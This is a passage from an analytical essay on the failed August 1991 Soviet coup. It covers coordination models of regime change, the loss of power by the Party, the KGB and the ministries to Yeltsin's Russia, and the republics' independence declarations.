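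A simplified version shows how this produces a tipping point. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of people he expects to side with the opposition. If reputation and integrity count equally, supporting the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) and supporting the opposition is worth S + x. He switches to the opposition when S exceeds 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.8 switches when he expects more than 20% of people to side with the opposition, and someone with x = 0.3 switches when he expects more than 70% to do so.

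*Private Truths and Public Lies*, a Living Economics teaching page on Kuran's work, calls a list of such tipping points in ascending order a threshold sequence. In another example with illustrative numbers, each of ten officials has a threshold, the number of others who must be dissenting openly before he joins them.

| Official | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
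| Sequence A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Sequence B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In sequence A, official 1 dissents unprompted. His dissent is enough for official 2 to join, the two of them are enough for official 3, and eventually all ten dissent. In sequence B, official 2 needs to see two others dissent and sees only one, so nobody joins official 1. The groups differ by one point in official 2's threshold, and their average threshold is 4.5 in A and 4.6 in B.

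The Soviet Union before August may have resembled sequence B. If the refusals in Moscow made even one well-placed official slightly less afraid, they could have turned it into sequence A. Kuran also gives people different weights, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A few visible defections by officers could therefore matter far more than the same number by ordinary citizens.

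An outside observer would have struggled to tell A from B in advance. Kuran's main example is Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. In his later article on the East European revolutions of 1989, *Now out of Never*, he argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments gave those governments an "aura of invincibility" and misled even themselves. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) describes computer simulations designed to test Kuran's model. It similarly treats institutions as stabilised sets of expectations, which helps explain how they can be reliable for years and then suddenly collapse.

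The theory fits Soviet officials better than the Soviet public. By 1991 ordinary people had been criticising the government openly for several years, and Russians had just elected Yeltsin, but officials still had careers to protect. If Grachev was telling the truth about his doubts, his silence at the planning meeting is a clear case of preference falsification. Kuran also warns that once a regime has fallen, writers can easily find causes that make its fall look inevitable.

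### Estimating the game from coup data

Most of this work is theory, but Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, tried to estimate a global game from actual coups. Their data, from the Cline Center's coup project, cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years (one country in one year). Of these, 463 had a failed coup and 376 had a successful one.

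In this model, each country-year is a game in two stages. A coup attempt occurs if its expected benefit to the participants, b, is positive. If an attempt occurs, potential participants receive private signals of the regime's strength and decide whether to join. With very accurate signals, the coup succeeds against any regime weaker than b / (1 + b), where b is measured relative to the cost of failure. This is the same threshold as 1 − c, where c = 1 / (1 + b) is the success probability needed by a person who gains b from success and loses 1 from failure.

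Separating the benefit of a coup from its feasibility makes it possible to ask which of the two a country's characteristics affect. Higher income, faster growth, a longer-lived regime and more democracy are all associated with a lower expected benefit, and so with fewer attempts. In a simulation that raised every country's democracy score by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, the number of coups fell by about 7%, from 398 to 370. The simulation used the smaller set of country-years with complete data.

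The results for regime strength are weaker because only country-years with a coup attempt provide information about it. Oddly, countries with more coup-proofing (institutions designed to protect rulers from coups) appear to have weaker regimes. The paper's suggested explanation is that governments adopt these measures because they are already vulnerable.

Baker and colleagues measured the size of an attack by classifying coups labeled as conspiracies in the data as weak and those labeled as popular as strong. All 198 weak attempts failed, while 71 of the 82 strong ones succeeded. The remaining 559 succeeded 55% of the time. The pattern fits a coordination game, but the weak attempts' 100% failure rate is suspicious. A plot that collapses early is more likely to be recorded as a mere conspiracy, so the label may partly reflect the outcome.

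They also estimated how well participants could judge the regime's strength. In their simplest version, the typical error in a private signal was about as large as the typical variation in strength between regimes, which suggests that potential plotters know rather little. Yet more reliable information hardly changed the simulated success rate. It mainly reduced the number of strong coups that failed, from three to about one, and three cases are too few to conclude much from.

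The study cannot resolve the puzzle of 1991 because it treats each country-year as a separate game in which nobody learns from an earlier coup. It lists interactions over time as a possible extension. It also counts an attempt as a success only if it removed the people in power, so a case like August 1991 is a failure regardless of what happened to the state four months later. According to the study, laboratory experiments have given only limited support to global games' predictions of people's choices.

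### Where the models do not fit 1991

These models all assume one regime with a single strength. In 1991, Gorbachev's presidency survived the Emergency Committee's attack, but the centre's hold on the republics collapsed when they challenged it afterwards. The coup's failure was good evidence that the Committee was weak, but it did not show whether the centre was strong enough to hold the republics.

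The basic repeated game also keeps the regime's strength constant, so only beliefs can change. Angeletos and colleagues extend the game so that shocks can change the strength too. A regime that survives the first attack has a strength above 0.4. If a shock then takes away 0.3, people know only that the strength is above 0.1, and with accurate enough signals a new attack can succeed. If the shock takes away more than 0.4, some people may find it worth attacking whatever the others do. The failed coup was plausibly such a shock, since it led to the arrest of the heads of the army and the KGB. It could also have lowered c, the loss people risk by defying the regime. If c falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the critical strength rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and a regime at 0.5 that survived the first attack is vulnerable to the next.

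The coup could have emboldened the republics by revealing a weakness that already existed, by creating a new one, or both. If it only revealed a weakness, some later crisis would probably have revealed it too, and less of the collapse should be blamed on the coup. Evidence of what republican leaders believed cannot settle the question on its own, because a leader who saw that Moscow had no usable army would have acted the same way whether Moscow lost it before the coup or because of it.

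Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, assumes that strength changes in the opposite direction, and that surviving a crisis lowers the risk from the next one of its kind. The evidence comes mainly from banking. Governments took 816 days to guarantee deposits after the bank failures that began in 1930, 18 days in 2008 and two days in 2023. That kind of learning requires officials who can draw lessons and rewrite the rules, but in the Soviet case the officials responsible for the army, the KGB and the police were plotters themselves.

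In another extension, Angeletos and colleagues let people observe the size of past attacks, but this fits the August coup less well than it first appears to. In that model, a large failed attack can lead straight to another because its size suggests that the regime is weak, while a small attack is a sign that the regime is strong. The August attack was a conspiracy of a few men. What mattered was who the attackers were and how their troops behaved, which a count of participants does not show.

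Finally, the models explain why republic leaders stopped fearing Moscow better than they explain why voters in the republics wanted to leave the Union. Kuran takes private preferences as given and defines them by how people would vote in secret. Most Ukrainian voters backed a renewed Union in March 1991 and independence in December, both times by ballot, so hidden preferences alone can hardly account for the change. Some voters must have changed their minds or understood the two questions as compatible.

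## How the Party, the KGB and the ministries lost their powers to Russia

By the end of August 1991 Gorbachev had lost the Party, his prime minister, his defence minister and the head of the KGB, and the Russian government had begun to put its own people in charge of Soviet ministries. If he had tried that autumn to hold the republics by force, or by controlling their money, he would have had few institutions to do it with.

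John Dunlop, an American specialist on Russian politics, argues in *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* (2003) that nothing could prevent the Union's collapse because taking part in the coup had compromised all the institutions that might ordinarily have tried to hold the country together: the Party apparatus, the secret police, the military-industrial complex, the Ministry of Defence and the state administration. He regards the events of December as the direct result of changes that the failed coup set in motion.

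Each institution on Dunlop's list was "compromised" by a different mixture of problems. A minister in prison cannot give orders, and an official who backed the plotters may stay in office but find that nobody obeys him. A rival can also take over an institution's buildings, files or telephone lines, even if most of its staff did nothing wrong.

### The Party

Oleg Shenin, the Party secretary for organisation, helped take the ultimatum to Gorbachev at Foros. According to Gordon Hahn's *Perestroika's Demise* (2000), Shenin then convened the Secretariat, which ordered central and many local committees to support the Emergency Committee. The local committees sent in daily reports on how people were reacting, but the Secretariat never told members to hold meetings or go out into the streets. Hahn suggests that the leaders may have thought this too risky after years of splits, or that they could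 only imagine taking power with memoranda and tanks.

After the coup failed, the Party's leaders denied responsibility. The Secretariat said it had known nothing in advance, which was untrue of at least one secretary, Shenin. Another secretary, Alexander Dzasokhov, claimed that the Secretariat had demanded from the start to see Gorbachev, but according to Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup*, the Kazakh leader, Nazarbayev, contradicted him.

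The evidence on the Party's local committees is more mixed. Yeltsin's government, which wanted to close the Party, reported that nearly 70% of them had backed the coup or tried to stay neutral. That figure groups cautious officials with enthusiastic supporters. According to Hahn, the Emergency Committee found strong support only in regions such as Saratov and Tambov, where the Party's first secretary also chaired the elected council. Where voters or deputies had chosen someone else as chair, the council did not support the coup.

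Yeltsin suspended the Russian Communist Party, the branch founded in 1990, on 23 August, and officials sealed the Central Committee's building in Moscow. Gorbachev resigned as general secretary the next day. In his statement, reprinted in *Gorbachev Resigns from the Communist Party* (1991), he criticised the Party's leading bodies for failing to oppose the coup and asked the Central Committee to dissolve itself. He also left the Communist parties of the republics to "determine their own fates", which had large consequences because it gave up the Party discipline that had tied republican ministers to Moscow.

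On 29 August the Soviet parliament suspended the Party across the country by 283 votes to 29, with 52 abstentions (RFE/RL, 1991). The deputies cited evidence that the Party had been involved in the coup, froze its money and told the Interior Ministry to protect its archives, but they rejected a motion to ban it.

On 6 November Yeltsin went further, disbanding both the Soviet and the Russian Communist parties on Russian territory and taking their property for the state. In the decree, reprinted as *Communist Party Banned* (1991), he argued that the Soviet party had never really been a party, because it had fused with the state and used the state as a tool. He also accused its leading bodies of preparing the ground for another coup. A year later, Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the dissolution of the Party's leading bodies but allowed members to keep their local branches.

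Hahn's own evidence shows that the Party was already weak before the coup, so the centre may not have lost much with it. Yeltsin had banned Party cells from Russian state bodies and enterprises in July, and Gorbachev had convened the Politburo, formerly the country's real government, only once between April and the coup. Russia's prosecutor had given local leaders who were both Party first secretaries and council chairmen until 20 August to choose one post. More than 300 chose the council and just over 150 chose the Party.

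Hahn cites Yegor Gaidar, who later ran Russia's economic reforms, for the view that the Party's regional and district committees went on mediating between enterprises and regulating the local economy until August 1991. So the Party's suspension closed an organisation that had lost its hold on politics but was still doing practical work in the provinces, and nobody had prepared a replacement.

### The KGB

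The KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had planned the coup, and investigators soon detained his first deputy, Viktor Grushko, as well. On 22 August Gorbachev put a career intelligence officer, Leonid Shebarshin, in temporary charge. Yeltsin objected, and a day later the post went to Vadim Bakatin, a liberal whom Gorbachev had removed as interior minister the previous winter to please the conservatives.

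Bakatin's job from the beginning was to take the KGB apart. In the decree appointing him, Gorbachev also told him to submit proposals for reorganising it. On 26 August Gorbachev announced that the KGB's troops would be transferred to the army, but the news agency TASS mentioned only the border troops, so it was unclear whether the special and communications troops were included.

Russia acted faster. On 24 August, Yeltsin placed the KGB-run government communications lines, including the Kremlin's coded channels, under Russian control (RFE/RL 1991). Other decrees transferred the KGB and Party archives to Russian archive officials, on the ground that they might otherwise be destroyed. The plotters had isolated Gorbachev days earlier by cutting his telephone lines, and now his secure communications depended, at least on paper, on Yeltsin.

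The Baltic republics closed their KGB branches with Moscow's help. Lithuania ordered an end to KGB activity on 23 August, and the same day a deputy head of the Soviet KGB signed an agreement for a 30-day handover. Bakatin agreed to send a group to Riga to help the Latvians dismantle theirs. The head of the Estonian KGB first said he answered to Moscow, and later said he was under the republic's control.

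A Soviet law of 3 December abolished the KGB and gave foreign intelligence to one service and domestic security to another, which the republics were to share. The central government had lost its main means of watching republican leaders, as well as a force that had tried to hold the Baltic capitals in January. Most of the officers found new employers. *Reflections On The Putsch That Failed* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2011) describes how Yeltsin broke up the KGB and notes that men from its ranks later led a centralised Russian state.

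### The army

The army had supplied the tanks, and its minister, Yazov, had sat on the Committee. Gorbachev first named the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, as acting defence minister. By 23 August, again under pressure from Yeltsin, he had replaced Moiseyev with Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander who had advised Yazov to withdraw. Pavel Grachev, who had planned with the plotters while talking to the White House, became first deputy minister. He was also to chair Russia's own defence committee, and so would serve both Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

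Shaposhnikov announced on television that he would replace 80% of the high command with younger men less likely to act against the constitution, a change that would have taken months. Yeltsin and then Gorbachev banned party political activity in the armed forces, which ended the system of political officers through which the Communists had watched over the army for seven decades.

Shaposhnikov's statement to *Izvestia* the same day mattered more. He said the armed forces would never again be used against their own people. In August it was still possible to argue that professional officers who had refused to obey an illegal committee might obey a lawful president. After the minister's promise, any republic's leader could reasonably assume that they would not.

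After the coup failed, even a republic on its way out of the Soviet Union could get a Soviet general removed. On 24 August a Latvian delegation in Moscow complained to Shaposhnikov about Fedor Kuzmin, the general commanding Soviet forces in the Baltic. Kuzmin had supported the coup and, according to the Latvian leader, Anatolijs Gorbunovs, had threatened to arrest him. Moscow sent a new commander the next day.

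On 23 August, however, Soviet soldiers kept Lithuanian police out of the Communist Party's headquarters in Vilnius and escorted Party officials from the building to a military base. When the police finally got in, they smelled burnt paper. Local commanders could still act, but no one in Moscow was willing any longer to order them to restore Soviet rule.

### The cabinet, the arms industry and the regions

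Pavlov, the prime minister, chaired a closed meeting of the Soviet cabinet at 6 p.m. on 19 August. According to notes that Gorbachev later read out, many of those present supported the Committee. He could name few ministers who had not. One was Nikolai Gubenko, the culture minister, who had offered to resign, although Gorbachev was not sure of the details. He also suggested Vladimir Shcherbakov, a deputy prime minister, but withdrew the name when his listeners objected.

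On 24 August Gorbachev set up a committee to manage the economy and choose a new cabinet. Four days later the Soviet parliament voted no confidence in Pavlov's government and gave that government's functions to the committee. The committee's chairman, Ivan Silayev, was Russia's prime minister. His deputies were Yuri Luzhkov, the deputy mayor of Moscow; Grigory Yavlinsky, an economist who advised Yeltsin; and Arkady Volsky, who headed an industrialists' association. None of the four held office in any republic other than Russia, although Gorbachev had said the day before that the new government must represent all the republics.

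Dunlop's list also includes the military-industrial complex, the ministries and factories that produced weapons. Two members of the Emergency Committee, Baklanov and Tizyakov, had spoken for it, and nobody of their standing was left to defend its budget. On 26 August Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of the Russian parliament, told Soviet deputies that he wanted to cut that year's defence spending by about 50 billion roubles and convert arms plants to civilian work faster.

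Yeltsin gave himself the power to appoint and dismiss local leaders in Russia's regions. He immediately removed the heads of four regional executive committees, and then lower-ranking officials in seven regions. On 21 August the Russian parliament had authorised him to appoint regional heads, although Russia's constitution gave the president no such power. The state administration on Russian territory, which had answered to both the Party and the government above it, now answered to him.

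### Why Yeltsin got the credit

A leader who survives a coup usually gains from it, at least for a time. Gorbachev could fairly claim to have helped defeat the plotters, because he had refused to sign their papers and so denied them the legal cover they wanted. In *The August Coup*, Siegelbaum compares the outcome with that of a failed military revolt in 1917 and observes that in both cases, whoever could most persuasively claim to have stopped the attempt benefited from it.

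Yeltsin's resistance to the coup was more visible than Gorbachev's because he defied it from a tank in front of television cameras, while Gorbachev refused the plotters' demands in a seaside house with its telephones cut off. Eurasia Daily Monitor explains Yeltsin's victory more simply, saying he won because he was in Moscow when the coup collapsed. He also had a popular mandate that Gorbachev lacked, having won 57% of the vote in Russia's presidential election that June.

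Gorbachev's record also counted against him. He had chosen the men who locked him up. He returned in the early hours of 22 August but did not go to the White House to thank its defenders. At a press conference that day he said the Party was still a progressive force, although the people who had just spent three days on the barricades saw it as the enemy. On 26 August he told the Soviet parliament that he had been too tolerant of reactionaries and had ignored warnings in the liberal press.

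Some deputies suspected Gorbachev of having known about the plot. Anatoly Lukyanov, the speaker of the Soviet parliament, had implied this in an interview on 19 August, and Gorbachev dismissed him as "simply a crook". No reliable evidence supports the suggestion by Lukyanov, who faced arrest himself. The suspicion still damaged Gorbachev because he had to spend his first days back in office answering it.

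### 23 August in the Russian parliament

Yeltsin publicly established his new position on the afternoon of 23 August, when Gorbachev came to the White House to address Russia's deputies. TASS's *Eltsin Humiliates Gorbachev* (1991) is the fullest record of the session.

Gorbachev began by praising Yeltsin's "outstanding role". He then announced the new heads of the army, the KGB and the police. The new Soviet interior minister, Viktor Barannikov, had been Russia's interior minister. Yeltsin himself had announced Barannikov's appointment at the KGB's headquarters.

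Gorbachev also disclosed an agreement with Yeltsin that if either president could not give instructions, the other would automatically receive his powers. The Soviet constitution gave that role to the vice president, but Yanayev was now under arrest. In effect, the president of one of the fifteen republics had become next in line for the Soviet presidency.

When Gorbachev mentioned the notes of the cabinet meeting, which Yeltsin had handed him earlier, he said he had not had time to read them. Yeltsin asked him to read them aloud. The Soviet president then read out the evidence against his own ministers to a hostile hall, reading it for the first time himself.

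Yeltsin's next request had more practical importance. Gorbachev had called everything the Russian leaders did during the coup "perfectly legitimate", and Yeltsin asked him to confirm this by presidential decree. Gorbachev protested that they had not agreed to "give away everything right away", but then accepted that he should issue the decree. Yeltsin passed him a folder of everything he and his colleagues had signed during the siege.

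The folder included a decree of 20 August declaring that all property in Russia belonged to Russia, except what was used for functions the republic had delegated to the Union. Yeltsin reminded Gorbachev that he had now promised to confirm it. Gorbachev replied that the wording needed to be more precise.

The deputies also asked Gorbachev whether he would ban the Communist Party as a criminal organisation. He refused, because he would not treat millions of workers and peasants as criminals for what their leaders had done. Yeltsin interrupted him to sign the decree suspending the Party in Russia. *Newsday* (1991) quotes Yeltsin introducing it with "On a lighter note". *Gorbachev Is Elbowed Aside on Yeltsin's Turf* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) describes Gorbachev repeating "Boris Nikolayevich", Yeltsin's first name and patronymic, while applause drowned him out.

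On 23 August Gorbachev was still the only person who could turn Russian claims on the Union into Soviet law, which is why Yeltsin asked for his signature. Gorbachev was using that power to approve the claims. He had little to bargain with for the moment, because he needed Yeltsin's support to remain president.

### Property, ministries and money

The property decree had the widest reach because it gave Russia a claim to the enterprises whose revenue the Soviet and Russian governments had been fighting over since 1990.

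On 24 August the Russian government issued decrees taking control of the Soviet economic ministries until a new Soviet cabinet was formed. It cited the old cabinet's "active participation" in the coup. The transfer covered Gossnab, the committee that allocated supplies to factories, and the Ministry for Economics and Forecasting. Yeltsin separately put the Ministry of Communications under a committee of the Russian parliament.

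Two days later, according to RFE/RL, eight Russian officials took temporary charge of central institutions, including the Soviet ministries of finance, trade and foreign economic relations, the State Bank and the bank that handled foreign debt and trade. On 23 August the State Bank's head, Viktor Gerashchenko, had told reporters that nothing there had changed.

Russia's takeover was incomplete. By 28 August the acting Soviet finance minister was Vladimir Rayevsky, not the Russian official named on 26 August, although Russian officials kept the trade, economy and foreign economic portfolios. In early September the Congress of People's Deputies created a new economic committee for all the republics, and Silayev became its chairman.

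In mid-November Yeltsin issued decrees claiming control of Russia's gold, diamonds and oil exports. On 19 December, without Gorbachev's confirmation, he dissolved Silayev's committee, which was still officially the Soviet government. The next day Russia abolished the State Bank and transferred the bank's assets on Russian territory to the Russian central bank.

The plotters had acted to stop a treaty that would have let the Union keep its currency, a budget and the gold and diamond reserves. Four months after the coup failed, Russia had taken over each of these on its own territory.

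### A second coup?

Some writers have therefore argued that one seizure of power failed in August 1991 and another succeeded. Hahn develops this argument furthest, although he calls the successful one a "revolution from above", meaning an extralegal takeover of state institutions by senior officials, who then use those institutions to overturn the existing order with little violence or mass participation. In his account, Yeltsin's side began this slowly in June 1990, when Russia declared sovereignty and started to claim Soviet property, and the coup's failure allowed them to finish by expropriating the central government.

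Yeltsin's defenders can point to his Decree No. 61 of 19 August, reprinted as *Eltsin Voids the Acts of the Putsch* (1991). He argued there that the plotters had paralysed the Soviet executive by removing the president, so the executive's branches in Russia, including the KGB and the army, would answer to Russia's elected president until the next emergency meeting of the Congress of People's Deputies. This is a respectable argument for a response to a coup in progress, but it fits some of the later measures much less well.

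| Date | Measure | Ground | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Yeltsin takes authority over Soviet executive bodies in Russia | The plotters had paralysed the lawful executive | The decree applied only until the Congress met, on 2 September |
| 20 August | Yeltsin claims state property in Russia | An earlier understanding with Gorbachev, according to Yeltsin | Gorbachev wanted different wording, and ownership had little to do with stopping the coup |
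| 23 August | Yeltsin suspends the Russian Communist Party | A pending investigation, and the Party's failure to register with Russia's Justice Ministry | No court had ruled on its guilt |
| 24 August | Russia takes over the economic ministries | The Soviet cabinet's part in the coup | A republic had no power over Soviet ministries under Soviet law |
| 28–29 August | The Soviet parliament dismisses the cabinet and suspends the Party | Their part in the coup | Few, since the Soviet Union's own legislature acted |
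| 6 November | Yeltsin disbands the Party in Russia | Its role in the coup and its alleged plans for another | The Constitutional Court later upheld only part of the ban |

Even people who had opposed the coup thought Yeltsin was going too far. On 23 August he suspended *Pravda* and five other Party newspapers. Anatoly Sobchak, the mayor of Leningrad, who had led the resistance there, told the Soviet parliament that the suspensions had not followed the law. Alexander Yakovlev, one of the main architects of perestroika, criticised them too.

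No independent body could settle these questions. The Soviet Union had a Constitutional Compliance Committee to identify breaches of the constitution, but on 26 August its chairman, Sergei Alekseev, told parliament that the committee had no power or authority and should be abolished. Russia also largely controlled the prosecution of the plotters. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had agreed on a joint team of investigators, but RFE/RL (1991) reported that the charges, including high treason, came from Russia's criminal code.

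The usual reply to Hahn is that Yeltsin filled a vacuum. If the institutions had already discredited themselves, as Dunlop argues, Russia only took over powers that nobody else could exercise. Eurasia Daily Monitor similarly attributes the collapse of the Soviet centres of power to leaders who had proved to be "incompetent adventurists". Capable people were also reluctant to serve. When deputies suggested that Eduard Shevardnadze return as foreign minister, he asked, "who needs a minister when there is no Soviet Union?"

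This describes the last ten days of August fairly well. Somebody had to run the supply system and the banks while the prime minister was in custody, and Silayev's team was available. The Soviet parliament accepted most of what had happened, even though many of its members disliked Yeltsin.

The claim that Russia was filling a power vacuum is harder to defend for the months after the coup. By early September the Soviet Union had a new defence minister, a new KGB chairman, a governing council made up of Gorbachev and the republics' leaders, and a committee to manage the economy. These bodies were weak, partly because Russia's government did not want them to be strong. Shevardnadze eventually took over the foreign ministry on 19 November and held it for exactly a month before Russia absorbed it. Because a Soviet government still existed in December, a vacuum cannot explain why Yeltsin dissolved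 it.

Yeltsin also created some of the power vacuum in August. Gorbachev filled the two most sensitive posts within a day of his return, but Yeltsin made him appoint other people. On 26 August Sobchak warned the Soviet parliament that dismantling the central institutions irrationally would be catastrophic, so he presumably thought there was still something to save.

Yeltsin's actions meet some of the conditions in the definition of a coup used here. He acted from inside the state, and several of his decrees had no basis in Soviet law. But he never used troops to enforce them, and Gorbachev, whose powers he was taking, had called the decrees issued during the August coup legitimate. The Soviet legislature also endorsed part of the result. Hahn's broader term fits better, particularly for November and December.

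Dunlop's claim that the coup left no way of saving the Union is slightly too strong. The coup destroyed the Party leadership and discredited the commanders of the army and the KGB, and Yeltsin could not have reversed either afterwards. But the economic ministries and the banks could have gone on serving a smaller union if Russia's government had wanted one. Russian officials took charge of most of these ministries and banks in the last week of August.

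## Why the republics left after the coup

In the last week of August 1991, while Russian officials were taking charge of the Soviet ministries and banks, six other republics declared independence. Two had done so before the coup and two during it. Four more followed by mid-December.

| Republic | Declaration of independence | Timing | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 11 March 1990 | Before the coup | 93% voted for independence in February 1991 |
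| Georgia | 9 April 1991 | Before the coup | Followed a referendum on 31 March |
| Estonia | 20 August 1991 | During the coup | Had announced a transition to independence in March 1990 |
| Latvia | 21 August 1991 | During the coup | Had announced a transition in May 1990 |
| Ukraine | 24 August 1991 | After the coup | Subject to a referendum on 1 December |
| Belarus | 25 August 1991 | After the coup | Gave constitutional force to a sovereignty declaration of July 1990 |
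| Moldova | 27 August 1991 | After the coup | |
| Azerbaijan | 30 August 1991 | After the coup | |
| Kyrgyzstan | 31 August 1991 | After the coup | |
| Uzbekistan | 31 August 1991 | After the coup | Held its referendum on 29 December |
| Tajikistan | 9 September 1991 | After the coup | |
| Armenia | 23 September 1991 | After the coup | Had announced the start of the process in August 1990 |
| Turkmenistan | 27 October 1991 | After the coup | |
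| Kazakhstan | 16 December 1991 | After the coup | |
| Russia | None | – | Renounced the 1922 union treaty on 12 December |

The authorities of the three Baltic republics, Armenia, Georgia and Moldova had boycotted the March referendum and were already trying to leave, so the coup gave them an opportunity more than a reason. The other eight republics, excluding Russia, had all taken part in the referendum and declared independence only after the coup failed.

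Declaring independence did not always mean leaving the Soviet Union. The political scientist Brian Taylor regards the declarations that followed Ukraine's as largely symbolic, and several of the governments that issued them kept negotiating a new union until late November. Why they declared independence in August and September is therefore a separate question from why the negotiations had failed by December.

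### A treaty nobody could guarantee

The treaty due for signature on 20 August would have left the organisation of defence with the central government. Republic leaders therefore had to trust that whoever commanded the army would respect the powers the treaty promised them. Then the defence minister, the KGB chairman and the interior minister tried to stop the signing by force.

This is a commitment problem, a bargain that fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to explain why states fight wars when both would be better off with a settlement. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, which some writers treat as a separate cause of war, are also commitment problems. The Soviet case fits this argument, because the negotiators had found a way to divide sovereignty in July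 but had no way to make the division last.

The coup also showed that soldiers would not use force for the plotters, which should have made a broken treaty less frightening. To see why republic leaders might still have decided to leave, suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader assigns a value of 10 to a treaty that the centre keeps, 6 to independence, and 0 to a return to Moscow's control by force. The table gives the expected value of signing and of leaving.

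| | 20% chance that the centre later revokes the treaty | 50% chance that the centre later revokes the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the centre forcibly stops the republic leaving | Sign 8, leave 3 | Sign 5, leave 3 |
| 10% chance that the centre forcibly stops the republic leaving | Sign 8, leave 5.4 | Sign 5, leave 5.4 |

A republic's leader would leave only if he both distrusted the union treaty and thought he could get away. The coup plausibly changed his view on both points in the same week. The centre was weak in the autumn of 1991, but a later president with a rebuilt KGB and a loyal army might not be. A leader who worried about this had good reason to leave while it was easy.

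A right to secede can ease the problem, because a member that can leave has less to fear from a broken promise. The Soviet constitution included this right, but an April 1990 law required approval by two-thirds of all eligible voters and allowed a transition of up to five years.

Leonid Kravchuk, the chairman of Ukraine's parliament, gave the clearest sign that this kind of distrust mattered. On 2 December he repeated that he would not sign Gorbachev's treaty, because he no longer trusted "vertical" partnerships and would accept only horizontal ones like the European Community. The leaders of Belarus and Central Asia had seen the same coup but kept negotiating. One likely reason is that the Central Asian republics depended on money from the Union budget, so a treaty was worth more to them. If the treaty is worth 14 in the example, signing is worth 7 even at a 50% risk of revocation, and the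 leader stays.

### Russia as the new centre

By September Russia had more power over the other republics than Gorbachev did. *Post-Soviet Russia*, by the Russian historian Roy Medvedev, describes officials in the central ministries who no longer knew what powers they had or whether they would keep their jobs. A republic that stayed in the Union might have to take orders from Yeltsin.

Yeltsin's press secretary, Pavel Voshchanov, made this worse on 26 August by announcing that Russia reserved the right to reopen the question of its borders with any neighbouring republic, apart from the Baltic ones, that left the Union. Reporters understood him to mean parts of Ukraine and Kazakhstan where many Russians lived. Alexander Rutskoi, Yeltsin's vice president, had to fly to Kyiv and then to the Kazakh capital, Alma-Ata, to calm both governments and confirm the existing borders.

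The political scientist Henry Hale offers a more general explanation that would apply even if Voshchanov had said nothing. He argues that a federation of ethnic regions is much more likely to break up if one region clearly dominates in population, as Russia did. That region's government can rival the federal government, and the smaller regions have reason to fear it. Hale compares the Soviet Union with the Russian Federation, which also has many ethnic republics but divides its ethnic Russian population among dozens of provinces, and which survived the 1990s. The comparison persuasively explains why the Soviet Union was fragile, but not why it broke up in 1991, since Russia had been the largest republic all along.

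The border threat can only partly explain why the republics left, because Ukraine declared independence two days before Voshchanov spoke. However, Ukraine's deputies had just seen Yeltsin bully Gorbachev in the Russian parliament on 23 August. In October, Yeltsin gave the other republics a further grievance by announcing that Russia would free most prices, which was bound to raise prices in every republic that used the rouble.

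Fear of Russia could also be a reason to keep the Union. Kazakhstan had a very long border with Russia and millions of Russian inhabitants, and its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, defended the Union almost as persistently as Gorbachev did. Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence, eight days after the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced that the Soviet Union was finished.

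### Communists who became national leaders

Local Communist leaders had a more personal reason to leave. In Russia, Yeltsin had suspended the Party and was dismissing regional officials who had supported the coup. Officials in Kyiv or Tashkent could expect similar treatment if a new union gave him influence there, and independence would put them beyond his reach.

Kravchuk had spent much of his career in the Ukrainian Party's ideology department. On 19 August he met General Varennikov, the Emergency Committee's envoy, in Kyiv, then appeared on television to urge people to stay calm and keep working. He neither supported the Committee nor condemned it. The Ukrainian Party's leaders instructed local committees to help the plotters. On 24 August parliament, where Communists held a majority, voted for independence, and fewer than ten deputies opposed it or abstained.

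Kravchuk, a former ideology official, left the Party, and at the end of August the parliament's leaders banned it in Ukraine. He had taken up the dissidents' main demand, independence, and on 1 December Ukrainians elected him president with 61.6% of the vote. The dissidents' best-known candidate, Viacheslav Chornovil, had spent years as a political prisoner and came second with 23.3%.

Fear of Yeltsin cannot fully explain the Communist deputies' votes. In July 1990, when Yeltsin had no power over them, the same parliament had voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that claimed a right to Ukraine's own armed forces and security service. Many Communists in Kyiv had wanted more power for Ukraine well before they needed protection from Moscow.

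The same change was cruder in Central Asia. The New York Review of Books quoted an assessment that one republic's Communist Party was prepared to give up many of its "ideological icons" but none of its power. On 16 September the Uzbek president, Islam Karimov, told Western journalists that his republic was not ready for full democracy or a market economy. Uzbekistan's two votes that year are better evidence of what Karimov wanted than of public opinion. In March, 95% of voters backed a renewed Union. On 29 December, three days after the Soviet Union ended, 98% voted for independence on a 94% turnout.

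Some republic leaders who had hesitated or supported the coup could not make the switch. Kakhar Makhkamov in Tajikistan and Nikolai Dementei in Belarus, both of whom had sided with the plotters, lost their posts before the end of August. Independence protected only leaders who could keep control of their parliaments.

### Solnick's bank run

The political scientist Steven Solnick, in *Stealing the State*, explains the Soviet collapse by what officials did with the property they managed. He writes that Soviet institutions suffered "the organizational equivalent of a colossal bank run". Depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money before others do, and their withdrawals can bring the bank down. Soviet officials who expected their organisations to fail rushed to take buildings, bank accounts and enterprises. Unlike depositors, Solnick notes, the officials did not own what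 they took.

In his article on the same subject, Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, builds this on an agency model, in which a superior relies on subordinates whose actions he cannot fully observe. The run develops in four steps:

1. Reforms give local officials more control over money and property, while it remains unclear who owns them.
2. Some officials begin to treat these assets as their own, and the centre does not punish them.
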